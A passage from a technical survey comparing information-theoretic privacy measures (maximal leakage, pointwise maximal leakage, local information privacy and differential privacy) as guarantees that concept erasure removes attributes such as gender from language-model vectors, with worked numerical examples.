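Maximal leakage can exceed any constant multiple of mutual information. Issa and colleagues prove this with the uniform-noise release. If the release outputs the true value with probability ½ + δ, its maximal leakage is log(1 + 2δ), which is about 2δ nats for small δ, while its mutual information is about 2δ² nats. The ratio is about 1/δ, so it grows without limit as δ approaches 0. When the release outputs the true value with the 55.9% probability used earlier, maximal leakage is 0.161 bits, 16 times the mutual information. With a tenth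 of that advantage over chance, maximal leakage is about 170 times the mutual information.

Mutual information can also rank two releases in the wrong order when an adversary tries to guess the secret. Issa and colleagues take an example from earlier work in computer security, and its smallest version has 256 equally likely secrets. The first release discloses the secret if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise outputs a fixed symbol. The second always discloses the first two of the secret's eight binary digits. The mutual information is 1.17 bits for the first release and 2 bits for the second, so by this measure the second leaks more. But the adversary guesses the whole secret correctly 12.9% of the time from the first release and only 1.6% of the time from the second. Maximal leakage is 5.04 bits for the first release and 2 bits for the second, so it ranks them in the same order as the adversary's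 success rates.

### One named concept or every concept

L(X→Z), like I(X;Z), covers every attribute that anyone could compute from the original vector. Replacing X with the concept A in the formula gives a narrower measure,

L(A→Z) = log Σ_z max_a P(z|a),

which covers the concept and any function of it, random or not. By data processing, L(A→Z) ≤ L(X→Z). A bound that covers every attribute is appealing, but it says almost nothing about most erasers.

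The reason is that most erasers are deterministic. Every output of a deterministic eraser has some input that produces it with probability 1, so the leakage factor is the number of possible outputs. The maps that pair the four words have two outputs, so L(X→Z) is 1 bit, although they reveal nothing about gender. The bound is uninformative about gender for any deterministic eraser with at least two outputs, because L(X→Z) is then at least 1 bit, and a two-valued concept can't leak more than 1 bit anyway. For continuous vectors, a deterministic eraser such as LEACE has infinitely many outputs, so L(X→Z) is infinite.

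Adding noise doesn't necessarily help. Issa and colleagues show that if X can be any real number, adding independent noise of any size still leaves L(X→Z) infinite, because inputs far enough apart remain distinguishable. The leakage becomes finite if the developer first clips the input. For a number clipped to the range from −1 to 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, their formula for continuous variables gives

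L(X→Z) = log(1 + 2/(σ√(2π))).

At σ = 1, this is 0.85 bits. If BERT's 768 numbers can all vary independently over that range, the total is about 650 bits. Reducing the total to 1 bit would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 880 to every number, and a 1-bit bound would still guarantee nothing about gender.

In the SSH example, coarse outputs leak less than noisy ones. Issa and colleagues compare two ways of disguising keystrokes that add the same average delay. Holding each keystroke for a random time leaks an average of 2 nats per keystroke. Sending keystrokes in regular batches leaks 1.5 nats, if the system drops keystrokes that overflow a batch, which happens with a probability of about one in a trillion. An eraser could similarly replace each vector with one of a small number of representative vectors. But the bound would be informative about a concept only if there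 were fewer representatives than values of the concept, and using so few would destroy the representation. The useful quantity for concept erasure is therefore L(A→Z).

### A certificate about the best probe

If the concept has K values and a probe answers g(z) when it sees z, the probe's balanced accuracy is

(1/K) Σ_z P(z | A = g(z)).

Every output contributes one term, and the probe makes that term as large as possible by answering with the value of A most likely to produce z. The best balanced accuracy is therefore (1/K) Σ_z max_a P(z|a), which is the leakage factor divided by K. So

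L(A→Z) = log(K × best balanced accuracy).

For two values, the best balanced accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance, so L(A→Z) = log(1 + total variation distance).

Balanced accuracy is the accuracy a probe would have in a population where every value of the concept was equally common. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) states the fact behind the identity, that guessing the secret itself gives the maximum leakage when all its values are equally likely. The shattering target creates such a population by splitting common values into pieces as rare as the rarest value.

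A maximal-leakage certificate for a named concept therefore limits how well even the best possible probe can do. A bound of 0.1 bits on gender is equivalent to saying that no probe has a balanced accuracy above 53.6%. The accuracy of any real probe gives a lower bound on the leakage. The nearest-neighbour classifier recovered dialect from erased tweet vectors with 57.3% accuracy, when the two dialects were almost equally common, so those vectors leaked at least about 0.2 bits.

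A rare trait shows how this differs from mutual information. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the trait and Z reveals it perfectly:

| Release | Mutual information | Maximal leakage L(A→Z) | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disclosure | 0.010 bits | 0.014 bits | 50.5% |
| Uniform noise | 0.010 bits | 0.161 bits | 55.9% |
| Rare trait, fully revealed | 0.011 bits | 1 bit | 100% |

The three releases have almost the same mutual information. The rare trait contributes little because most people's status was already nearly certain. A developer could therefore certify that a release leaks 0.011 bits about a medical condition when it reveals everyone's diagnosis.

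A certificate is harder to convert into a limit on plain accuracy. The best plain accuracy is at most the leakage factor times the share of the most common value, but this limit can exceed 100%, as when a share of 90% and a factor of 1.4 give 126%. Issa and colleagues also prove that the chance of guessing any target can rise by at most 1 − e^(−L), with L in nats. For uniform noise this limit is 10.6 percentage points, while the true rise for the concept is 5.9. They prefer to measure the gain as a ratio because secrets like passwords are hard to guess, so even a large relative gain adds few percentage points. For gender, where blind guessing already succeeds half the time, balanced accuracy is easier to interpret.

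L(A→Z) also needs more data than L(X→Z). It stays the same if women become rarer, because it uses only P(z|a). But P(z|a) depends on how women's and men's texts are distributed, since

P(z|a) = Σ_x P(x|a) P(z|x).

When the developer has only samples, maximal leakage is itself hard to estimate.

### Fixing the secret in advance

Wang, Lin and Fanti (2024), in *Statistic Maximal Leakage*, remove the dependence on how the texts are distributed without giving up the named secret. Their setting is the release of a dataset whose owner wants to hide one statistic, such as the share of people in some category. The definition carries over to any concept that X determines. It takes the worst case over all distributions of X, which turns out to mean choosing one input x_a for each value of the concept:

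statistic maximal leakage = max over choices of x_a of log Σ_z max_a P(z|x_a).

Statistic maximal leakage always lies between L(A→Z) and L(X→Z). For the four words paired by role, L(A→Z) is zero. But under the worst distribution, every man is a king and every woman is a waitress, so the role reveals the gender and statistic maximal leakage is 1 bit. It can be zero only if every man's word has the same output distribution as every woman's. All four words then have the same output distribution, so this measure can certify perfect erasure only if the eraser removes all information about X from Z.

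Wang and colleagues report what looks like a counterexample. Using census data, they hid the difference between the proportions of white and non-white people with high incomes. At zero leakage, a classifier trained on the released data still predicted income fairly well. Its AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.89 to 0.75. By their formula, a release with zero leakage can't depend on the original dataset's proportions. The classifier probably still worked because the analysis treats the list of attribute combinations that occur in the data, including income, as known. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the secret had little to do with the task.

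Naming the secret did help at other settings. In a related test on the same data, a mechanism built to protect one named statistic distorted the data less than one designed for maximal leakage, at the same level of statistic maximal leakage.

Computing the measure is NP-hard in general, although Wang and colleagues give a fast exact method for deterministic mechanisms. The hardness comes from secrets with many values, whereas for gender a program only has to compare every man's input with every woman's. Computing the measure efficiently for continuous data remains an open problem, and most erasure methods treat language-model vectors as continuous.

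### More than one release

If a company releases several vectors for the same text, together they can leak more about a concept than the sum of their separate leakages. Suppose X contains two binary digits. One is a fair coin toss, and the other equals the toss for men and its opposite for women. Each digit alone is independent of gender, so its leakage is zero, but the two together reveal gender completely.

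The composition rule of Issa and colleagues doesn't prevent this. If two releases use independent randomness, L(X→(Z₁,Z₂)) is at most the sum of L(X→Z₁) and L(X→Z₂). The rule needs the outputs to be independent once X is known, and the two digits meet that condition for X but not for gender. A safe version for the concept is

L(A→(Z₁,Z₂)) ≤ L(A→Z₁) + L(X→Z₂).

The bound holds because, whatever X is, the second output has probability at most max_x P(z₂|x). For the two digits, it gives 0 + 1 = 1 bit, which is exact. Statistic maximal leakage does add up, even when the second mechanism depends on the first output. This is possible because its worst case already assigns each digit a full bit.

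Makur and Singh (2025), in *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks*, tighten the safe sum. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what each one depends on directly. Writing M for the leakage factor, their simplified bound for this case is

M(A→(Z₁,Z₂)) ≤ M(A→Z₁) · M(X→Z₂) − [M(X→Z₂) − 1] · D.

The correction D is a Doeblin coefficient, which measures how much distributions overlap. Here it is the sum, over all combinations of Z₁ and X, of each combination's smallest probability given any value of the concept.

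Suppose that Z₁ and X are noisy copies of gender with independent errors, each correct 70% of the time, and that Z₂ reports X correctly 70% of the time. The true leakage is 0.49 bits. The safe sum gives 0.97 bits, and the new bound, with D = 0.6, gives 0.78 bits. Z₁ and Z₂ are independent given gender in this example, so a developer who could calculate L(A→Z₂) directly could add it to L(A→Z₁) and get a tighter bound of 0.70 bits.

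The improvement mostly disappears for language models. If no vector occurs with two values of the concept, D is zero and the bound is the safe sum again. BERT's vectors come close to this, since a probe can predict gender from them with 99.4% accuracy. The theorem also requires that the second-highest probability any input gives to an output, summed over all outputs, is at most 1. A deterministic eraser fails this requirement if two of its outputs each come from several inputs. Makur and Singh prove that a looser condition is enough, but only for variables with four values.

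### Rare outputs

Maximal leakage takes the worst case over targets but averages over outputs. For each output z, let F(z) be the largest value of P(z|a)/P(z) over concept values a, which is the largest factor by which that output raises the probability of any concept value. The leakage factor is the average of F(z), so, like mutual information, it can be small even when a rare output reveals the concept. Issa and colleagues explicitly accept this, since their threat model allows an output to give the secret away if it is rare enough. Rare disclosure therefore scores only 0.014 bits, less than a tenth of the figure for uniform noise, although it exposes 1% of people completely.

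The average does limit how many people a release can expose. Ding, Farokhi and colleagues (2025), in *α-leakage Interpretation of Rényi Capacity*, derive a bound of this kind for Sibson mutual information. In the limit of maximal leakage, it says that the probability of an output with F(z) above t is at most the leakage factor divided by t. For rare disclosure and t just below 2, this gives about 50%, which is far too high. A better bound uses the fact that F(z) is never below 1:

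P(F(z) ≥ t) ≤ (leakage factor − 1) / (t − 1).

For a balanced two-valued concept, F(z) = 2 means certainty, so the share of people whose value a release fully reveals is at most the leakage factor minus 1. For rare disclosure, this bound is 1%, which equals the actual share.

*Beyond Epsilon* (2026) makes the same distinction. It finds that the maximum of guessing leakage over all priors, which equals maximal leakage when every input can occur, bounds all the average-case measures it considers but not those defined on single outputs. A developer who has only maximal leakage to work with can protect individuals by making it extremely small. For the expected number of complete disclosures of gender among a million people to be less than one, L(A→Z) would have to be below about 0.0000014 bits.

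## What do local information privacy and pointwise leakage guarantee?

A developer who wants to protect each person, and not only people on average, can limit what every single output reveals. The basic quantity is the lift, the probability of a concept value after seeing an output divided by its probability before:

lift(a,z) = P(a|z) / P(a) = P(z|a) / P(z).

The two forms are equal by Bayes' rule. A lift of 1 means the output gives no information about that value. A lift of 10 means the value is ten times as likely as before, and a lift of 0 rules it out. Mutual information is the average of log lift, so a large but rare lift barely affects it.

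### Limiting lift in both directions

The idea of limiting every lift goes back at least to du Pin Calmon and Fawaz (2012), in *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, who called it information privacy. They considered the definition "unwieldy" but thought it captured the real goal of privacy, which is that beliefs about the secret should hardly change. Their secret was a whole database. Jiang, Li and Tandon (2020), in *Local Information Privacy and Its Application to Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation*, argue that this version is impractical because the joint distribution of all users' data is too complex to write down. Their local version, LIP, applies to one person's data and can protect a hidden attribute that correlates with the data. For erasure, the hidden attribute is the concept and the data are the original vector. A mechanism satisfies ε-LIP for the concept if

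e^−ε ≤ lift(a,z) ≤ e^ε

for every concept value a and every output z that can occur. Here ε is a limit in nats that the developer chooses, and it has nothing to do with the funnel's ε(u). At ε = 0.1, no output can move a probability of 50% below 45.2% or above 55.3%. If the concept has only two values, the upper end drops to 54.8%, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

A closely related condition compares two values of the concept with each other. LDP with respect to the concept requires

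P(z|a) ≤ e^ε · P(z|a′)

for every output z and every pair of values a and a′. Seeing z multiplies the odds of a against a′ by P(z|a)/P(z|a′), so the condition says that no output can change the odds between two values by more than a factor of e^ε. Zarrabian and colleagues define both conditions for the same chain of secret, data and output as in erasure.

Each condition implies the other, with at most a doubling of ε. Suppose that LDP with respect to the concept holds. The overall probability of an output is a weighted average:

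P(z) = Σ P(a′) P(z|a′).

Every term P(z|a′) lies between e^−ε · P(z|a) and e^ε · P(z|a), so the average does too. Dividing P(z|a) by that average gives a lift between e^−ε and e^ε, which is ε-LIP. In the other direction, P(z) cancels from a ratio of two lifts:

P(z|a) / P(z|a′) = lift(a,z) / lift(a′,z) ≤ e^ε / e^−ε = e^(2ε).

So ε-LIP gives 2ε-LDP with respect to the concept. It also limits mutual information:

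I(A;Z) = Σ P(a,z) log lift(a,z) ≤ ε nats,

because an average can't exceed its largest term. This last step uses only the upper limit on lift.

For the uniform-noise release, the two lifts are 1.118 and 0.882, with logarithms 0.112 and −0.126, so the release satisfies LIP with ε = 0.126. Its LDP parameter is 0.237, a little less than twice ε. LIP bounds the mutual information by 0.126 nats, which is loose, since the true value is about 0.007 nats, 18 times smaller.

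These limits hold for every probe, as mutual information bounds do. If a program merges several outputs into one answer, the probability of a concept value given that answer is a weighted average of its probabilities given the separate outputs, so it stays within the same limits. Jiang and colleagues use this to prove that no further processing can break an LIP guarantee.

### Pointwise maximal leakage

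LIP starts from a formula. PML starts from an adversary and arrives at half of the same formula. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* uses the guessing game behind maximal leakage but fixes the output that the adversary has seen. PML is the largest possible gain from seeing z, over all targets U that the adversary might want to guess:

ℓ(A→z) = sup over U of log [ max_u P(u|z) / max_u P(u) ].

The answer is the logarithm of the largest lift:

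ℓ(A→z) = log max_a P(a|z)/P(a).

The proof for maximal leakage also works for a single output. No target's gain can exceed the largest lift, and the shattering construction gives a target whose gain equals it.

As with maximal leakage, PML has the same value if the adversary wants a payoff instead of a correct guess. The adversary chooses an action w and receives a nonnegative gain g(a,w). PML is then the log of the largest ratio, over all such g, of the best expected gain after seeing z to the best expected gain before. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* proves that every guessing target has a gain function with the same leakage, and vice versa.

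PML measures the worst case, and it equals the logarithm of the best average return a gambler could get at fair odds after seeing z. Fair odds mean that a bet of 1 on value a pays 1/P(a) if it wins, so without Z every bet returns 1 on average. After seeing z, a bet on a returns lift(a,z) on average, so the best bet returns the largest lift.

Maximal leakage averages the largest lift of each output and then takes the log, so quite different mechanisms can have the same maximal leakage. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* compares two mechanisms for a secret with three equally likely values, both with an average of 2. In one, every output has a largest lift of 2. In the other, one output in six reveals the secret completely, with a lift of 3, and the remaining outputs have largest lifts of 2 and 1.5, which bring the average down to 2.

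Every mechanism automatically satisfies a PML limit of log(1/p), where p is the probability of the concept's rarest value, as Grosse, Saeidian and Oechtering (2023) note in *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage*. This is because no probability can rise above 1, so no lift can exceed 1/p. For balanced gender the limit is 0.69 nats, so a certificate with ε = 1 would guarantee nothing. For a trait that 1% of people have, the limit is 4.6 nats, and ε = 1 guarantees that no output raises anyone's probability of having the trait above 2.7%.

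### Every output, or all but a few

The strictest guarantee based on PML, ε-PML, requires ℓ(A→z) ≤ ε for every output that can occur. It also applies to every function of the concept and still holds after any further processing of the output. Over several releases, the limits add, provided that the limit on the second release holds given each possible output of the first. This condition matters in the earlier example of two binary digits that reveal gender only when combined. Each digit alone has a PML of zero, but once an adversary knows the first, the second reveals gender completely. The second digit's conditional PML is therefore 0.69 nats, which is also the total for the pair.

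A weaker version, (ε,δ)-PML, allows outputs with a total probability of at most δ to exceed the limit by any amount. Rare disclosure satisfies (0, 0.01)-PML, since only 1% of its outputs reveal anything. A developer who quotes such a certificate accepts that up to a fraction δ of people may have no protection.

As *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* points out, the weaker version can also fail when someone processes the outputs further. Suppose someone merges each of the two disclosures in the rare-disclosure release with a randomly chosen half of the blanks. The two resulting outputs each have a probability of 50%, and each raises the probability of one gender from 50% to 50.5%. Nobody's gender is certain any more, but every output now has a PML of about 0.01, so the (0, 0.01) guarantee fails. A probe can merge outputs in this way, so a certificate must still hold after merging.

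The paper's fix, event maximal leakage, requires a PML of at most ε for every output that any processing could produce with a probability of at least δ. For rare disclosure with δ = 0.01, the worst case combines one of the disclosures, which has a probability of 0.005, with blanks of equal total probability. The largest lift is then the average of 2 and 1, so ε must be at least log 1.5, or 0.41 nats. Finding this worst case takes little compute when the probabilities are known, because a program only has to sort the outputs by lift for each concept value and add up their probabilities until the total reaches δ.

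### Does it matter if a probability falls?

PML drops the lower limit that LIP places on lift. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* suggests that this limit may be unnecessary because probabilities must add up to 1. If a balanced concept has two values and an output makes one of them very unlikely, the other becomes nearly twice as likely, and PML measures that increase.

The argument is weaker when the concept has many values. Suppose there are 28 equally common occupations and one output never occurs for nurses. Anyone who sees that output knows the person isn't a nurse. LIP and LDP with respect to the concept both fail for every finite ε, just as they would if the release included the occupation itself. If the release otherwise treats all occupations alike, its PML is only 0.036 nats. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* gives a general version of this example and calls the LIP result overly pessimistic,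 since 27 of 28 people weren't nurses to begin with.

Two years later some of the same researchers supplied a reason for keeping the lower limit. Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Information Density Bounds for Privacy*, consider an adversary who wants to avoid mistakes. Their measure, pointwise maximal cost, is the log of the largest factor by which an output can reduce the adversary's chance of a wrong guess, or any other non-negative expected cost. It equals

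log max_a P(a)/P(a|z),

so limiting it to ε is the same as requiring every lift to be at least e^−ε. LIP is therefore a limit on both kinds of adversary at once.

An employer who refuses to risk hiring anyone with a certain medical condition is an adversary of the second kind. Suppose 1% of applicants have the condition, and a release clears 1% of the healthy applicants (it reveals that they are healthy) while giving everyone else the same output. Hiring a random applicant carries a 1% risk and hiring a cleared one carries none, so the employer will prefer cleared applicants. The PML of this release is about 0.01 nats, because the probability of being healthy rises only from 99% to 100%. However, its pointwise maximal cost is infinite, because the probability of having the condition falls from 1% to zero.

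For concept erasure, this is a good reason to take the lower limit seriously, since discrimination often works by exclusion. But the value can be infinite even when the output reveals very little. Saeidian and colleagues acknowledge that this would happen if a condition affected one person in a billion and the output showed that someone didn't have it.

How strongly the two limits are linked depends on the probability of the rarest value. If an output rules out some value a, the remaining values have a total probability of 1 − P(a) before the output and 1 after it, so at least one of them has a lift of 1/(1 − P(a)) or more. A PML limit below log 1/(1 − p), where p is again the probability of the rarest value, therefore prevents any output from ruling out a value. Saeidian and colleagues prove that a PML limit below this threshold also implies LIP and LDP with finite parameters. For balanced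 gender, the threshold is 0.69 nats, which is also the ceiling on PML, so any PML limit below that ceiling gives the other two guarantees as well. For a trait with a prevalence of 1%, the threshold is 0.01 nats, and few useful releases will stay below it. Above the threshold, the best mechanisms for PML can use zero probabilities, which LIP and LDP never allow.

Gaussian noise causes a similar problem even without exact zeros. Suppose X is −1 for one gender and +1 for the other, and the eraser adds noise with standard deviation σ. An output z then changes the odds by a factor of e^(2z/σ²), which grows without limit as z grows, so the release satisfies neither LIP nor LDP for any finite ε. Such extreme outputs are rare. With σ = 10, about 99.7% of outputs have a PML below 0.26 nats. Saeidian and colleagues show that Gaussian noise puts no finite limit on pointwise maximal cost for any bounded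 secret, and they bound the probability of large values instead. Developers who add Gaussian noise to an erased vector should therefore expect a guarantee that includes a δ.

Zarrabian and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in simulations with 1,000 random joint distributions, where the secret had five possible values and the data had 17. Before any privacy mechanism was applied, the log of the largest lift ranged from 0.02 to 1.64, while the log of the smallest ranged from −12 to −0.06. A symmetric limit therefore mostly restricts how far probabilities can fall. They propose setting the two limits separately, with a tighter limit on increases than on decreases. The limit on increases then bounds mutual information, and the sum of the two limits gives an LDP parameter.

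### A rare trait and a revealing output

The measures differ most for rare concepts. Suppose 1% of people have a trait, and erasure leaves one clue to it, which appears in 5% of the erased vectors and raises the probability of the trait to 10%.

| | Clue present | Clue absent |
|---|---|---|
| How often it happens | 5% | 95% |
| Probability of the trait afterwards | 10% | 0.53% |
| Lift for having the trait | 10 | 0.53 |
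| Lift for not having it | 0.91 | 1.005 |
| PML | 2.30 nats | 0.005 nats |

Half of the people with the trait show the clue (0.05 × 0.10 / 0.01), compared with 4.5% of everyone else. The mutual information, the average of the log lifts, is 0.0085 nats. Maximal leakage is log(0.5 + 0.955), or 0.37 nats, so the best probe has a balanced accuracy of 73%. The PML of the clue is log 10, or 2.30 nats, and the LIP parameter is the same because no lift is as low as 1/10. The LDP parameter with respect to the concept is log(0.5/0.045) = log 11, or 2.40 nats.

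All of these figures are correct, but they describe different risks. The figure of 0.0085 nats means that an adversary learns very little from the vectors about a typical person. For someone who shows the clue, however, the probability of having the trait rises tenfold. PML measures that rise directly, while LDP measures the change in odds, from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9, which is a factor of 11. The two factors are close for a rare trait because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when both are small.

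The PML figure also follows from the LDP figure. If LDP holds with parameter ε, everyone without the trait produces the clue with at least e^−ε times the probability of those who have it. This puts a floor under P(z), and *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* gives the resulting limit:

PML ≤ −log( p + e^−ε (1 − p) ).

With p = 0.01 and e^ε = 11, the right-hand side is −log(0.01 + 0.09) = log 10, so the bound is exact in this example.

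Two other ways of scoring an output fail on this example. The first measures how much better the adversary can guess the trait itself after seeing the output. The best guess is "no" both before and after the clue, and its chance of being right falls from 99% to 90%, so the score is negative. The second, du Pin Calmon and Fawaz's maximum information leakage, is the largest drop in entropy that any output causes. The clue raises the entropy from 0.056 to 0.325 nats, because a 10% chance is less certain than a 1% chance, so the maximum of 0.023 nats comes from the harmless output instead. Lift avoids both problems because it compares each value's probability before and after the output, whether or not the adversary becomes more certain overall.

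### What a developer has to know

Local differential privacy (LDP) on inputs compares how likely a given output is from each of two original vectors, x and x′, so anyone who knows the mechanism can check it. The measures for a named concept, including maximal leakage, also depend on which vectors people with each concept value have.

| Measure | The mechanism | How vectors are distributed for each concept value | How common each concept value is |
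|---|---|---|---|
| LDP on inputs | needed | not needed | not needed |
| LDP with respect to the concept | needed | needed | not needed |
| Maximal leakage of the concept | needed | needed | not needed |
| LIP, PML and mutual information | needed | needed | needed |

The last two columns together make up the joint distribution of concept and representation. In *On Properties and Optimization of Information-theoretic Privacy Watchdog*, Sadeghi, Ding and Rakotoarivelo (2020) assume this distribution is known or can be estimated. One of their examples is the link between soft drinks and diabetes, for which published statistics exist. No such statistics exist for gender and the 768 numbers of a BERT vector, so a developer must estimate the distribution from labeled texts and allow for estimation error.

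A wrong estimate of how common the concept is can greatly change the PML. Suppose a developer tests the release with the clue on a sample in which half the people have the trait. The clue still appears for 50% of those with the trait and 4.5% of the others, but the largest lift is 1.83 and the PML is 0.61 nats. In the real population, where 1% have the trait, the PML is 2.30 nats. If the trait became rarer still, the PML would approach 2.40, which is the LDP parameter. Saeidian and colleagues combine earlier results to show that, in general, a mechanism satisfies ε-LDP exactly when it satisfies ε-PML for every prior that gives each value nonzero probability. A developer who is unsure how common a concept is can therefore certify LDP with respect to it, because that guarantee doesn't depend on how common the concept is.

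The guarantee still depends on the distribution of vectors for each concept value. As in the example of the kings and waitresses, a map that leaks nothing about gender in one dataset can reveal it completely in another. Jiang and colleagues address this by requiring LIP to hold for every joint distribution in a plausible set. With a larger set, the developer needs to know less, but the requirement is stricter. If the set contains every possible joint distribution, it includes cases in which the concept is the vector itself, so the requirement becomes LDP on inputs.

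Knowing the distribution of the data can also justify a lower leakage figure for the same release. Saeidian and colleagues analyze the average of independent numbers from a fixed range, released with Laplace noise, a standard tool of differential privacy. If the noise gives a differential privacy parameter of 1, the pointwise maximal leakage for any one person's number is at most 1, whatever the distribution. If the numbers are uniformly distributed, it is 0.54. The lower figure holds only if the numbers are independent and uniform, and someone who sees just the released average can't check either assumption.

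## When does differential privacy limit information about a concept?

Differential privacy doesn't measure leakage directly. It requires that an observer of the output be unable to tell certain situations apart with much confidence. Two output distributions P and Q are ε-indistinguishable if, for every event E,

P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) and Q(E) ≤ e^ε · P(E).

At ε = 0, the two distributions are identical. At ε = 0.1, an event can be at most about 10.5% more likely under one than under the other. The condition holds regardless of the adversary's computing power.

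A claim that a system is differentially private with ε = 1 means little until the developer states which situations are indistinguishable. In concept erasure, these could be two training sets that differ in one record, two inputs to the mechanism, or two values of the concept.

### Training sets, inputs and concept values

Differential privacy was first developed for databases, where an institution holds many people's records and releases something computed from all of them, such as a statistic or a trained model. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) recounts that Dalenius had earlier proposed a stricter goal, that a database should reveal nothing about a person that could not be learned without it. Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this goal and instead proposed differential privacy, which requires that adding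 or removing one person's record hardly change the probability of any answer.

*On the Relation Between Identifiability, Differential Privacy and Mutual-Information Privacy* (Wang, Ying and Zhang, 2015) calls differential privacy a relative guarantee, because it limits what an adversary learns from a person's presence in the database beyond what the adversary already knew. But the way texts reveal gender is a fact about the whole population, and a model can learn it just as well from a training set that leaves out any one person. Differential privacy for training sets therefore allows the model to learn how texts reveal gender.

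Suppose an engineer writes an encoder by hand, without looking at any data, to count "he" and "she" in a text. The encoder doesn't depend on a training set, so it satisfies differential privacy for training sets with ε = 0, the strictest level. But its output reveals the gender of almost everyone whose biography it processes. The same problem arises if a developer trains an eraser with differential privacy. The guarantee protects the people in the training data from someone who inspects the finished eraser, but it doesn't limit what a vector computed from a person's own text reveals about that person.

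Local differential privacy (LDP) instead compares inputs, requiring P(z|x) ≤ e^ε · P(z|x′) for every output z and every two inputs x and x′. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2014) describes its setting as one where people don't trust whoever collects their data, and traces the idea to randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. In its simplest form, a respondent gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the false answer otherwise, so anyone can plausibly deny the answer on record. For an eraser, the input is a person's whole vector, and the mechanism has to randomise every vector it releases.

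LDP with respect to the concept compares P(z|a) with P(z|a′) for two values of the concept. LDP on inputs implies it with the same ε, because P(z|a) is an average of P(z|x) over the vectors of people with concept value a, and if all the P(z|x) lie within a factor e^ε of one another, so do their averages. The converse is false. The map that pairs king with queen and waiter with waitress satisfies LDP with respect to gender at ε = 0, but it doesn't satisfy LDP on inputs for any finite ε, because king and waiter never produce the same output.

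Even local differential privacy (LDP) limits only how far an output can move an adversary's odds, and the adversary may start out nearly certain. If 90% of people share a concept value, the odds that a given person has it are 9 to 1 before the release. At ε = 1, an output can raise them to about 24 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

### From indistinguishable outputs to mutual information

Indistinguishability limits mutual information in two steps. The first bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two ε-indistinguishable distributions. Let r(z) = P(z)/Q(z), which must lie between e^−ε and e^ε. The average of r under Q is 1, because the probabilities P(z) add up to 1. The divergence is also an average under Q:

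KL(P‖Q) = Σ Q(z) · r(z) log r(z).

The function r log r is convex, so for a fixed average of r the sum is largest when r takes only its two extreme values. To average 1, r must equal e^ε with probability 1/(e^ε + 1) and e^−ε the rest of the time. Substituting these values gives

KL(P‖Q) ≤ ε · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = ε · tanh(ε/2) nats.

Cuff and Yu (2016) give this proof in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, where they write the result in an equivalent form. Randomised response reaches the bound, so no smaller bound holds for all pairs of ε-indistinguishable distributions. The bound is about ε²/2 for small ε and close to ε for large ε.

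The second step shows that mutual information can't exceed the largest divergence between any two concept values. By definition,

I(A;Z) = Σ P(a) · KL( P(z|a) ‖ P(z) ).

Here P(z) is the average of P(z|a′) over all values a′. Divergence is convex in its second argument, so the divergence from an average is at most the average of the divergences:

I(A;Z) ≤ Σ P(a) P(a′) · KL( P(z|a) ‖ P(z|a′) ) ≤ ε · tanh(ε/2).

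A developer who has established LDP with respect to the concept needs no further steps to limit the information about it. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.005 nats, 20 times smaller than the limit of ε nats that follows from bounding every lift.

For LDP on inputs, the same two steps with X in place of A bound I(X;Z). The data-processing inequality then gives

I(A;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ ε · tanh(ε/2)

for every concept that anyone could compute from the vector. The bound doesn't depend on how the data are distributed, and it holds for continuous vectors as well as for finite lists of words. It also limits the useful information in Z, since I(X;Z) covers everything that Z reveals about X.

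For small ε and finitely many inputs, Kairouz and colleagues found that the maximum of I(X;Z) is, to leading order, ½ε² times the largest value of P(E)(1 − P(E)) over sets E of inputs. That product is at most ¼, so I(X;Z) is at most about ε²/8 nats, a quarter of the general bound.

Low mutual information doesn't imply differential privacy. Rare disclosure leaks only 0.01 bits, but it isn't differentially private for any finite ε, because it can never disclose a "1" when the concept is 0. Alvim and colleagues show that ε can be large even when mutual information, maximized over all distributions of the secret, is small. Their example resembles the earlier one of an output that never occurs for nurses. Each output almost rules out one secret among many, which conveys little information but greatly lowers that secret's odds.

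### A balanced concept with two values

For a two-valued concept A, indistinguishability limits a probe's balanced accuracy to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the probability of a true answer in randomised response. Suppose a probe answers "1" with probability p when A=1 and with probability q when A=0. Indistinguishability requires p ≤ e^ε · q and, for the answer "0", 1 − q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p). The balanced accuracy, (1 + p − q)/2, is largest when both conditions hold with equality. Then p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and q = 1 − p, so the balanced accuracy equals p.

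| ε | Largest factor by which odds can change | Best probe, at most | Largest possible I(A;Z) | General bound ε·tanh(ε/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 0.00125 nats | 0.0050 nats |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 0.111 nats | 0.462 nats |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 0.690 nats | 7.99 nats |

Randomised response attains the limits on the odds, the best probe and I(A;Z) in every row. Kairouz and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal mechanism with no more outputs than inputs, in which the probabilities of each output under any two inputs are either equal or differ by a factor of e^ε. With two inputs this leaves randomised response, so no other mechanism with the same ε leaks more about a two-valued concept.

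At ε = 0.1 the certificate is strong. At ε = 1 a probe can be right almost three-quarters of the time, which few people would call erasure. At ε = 8 the guarantee still holds but is useless for gender, because the mechanism may reveal 0.690 of the concept's 0.693 nats of entropy.

*Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (Ünsal and Önen, 2022) describes an earlier result that gives the same limit in terms of maximal leakage, as log(2e^ε/(1 + e^ε)).

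For a concept with K values, balanced accuracy is at most e^ε/(K − 1 + e^ε), because if one value gives an output with probability m, each of the other K − 1 values must give it with probability at least m · e^−ε. For 28 occupations and ε = 1, the limit is 9.1%, compared with 3.6% for guessing.

### Tighter bounds when X reveals little

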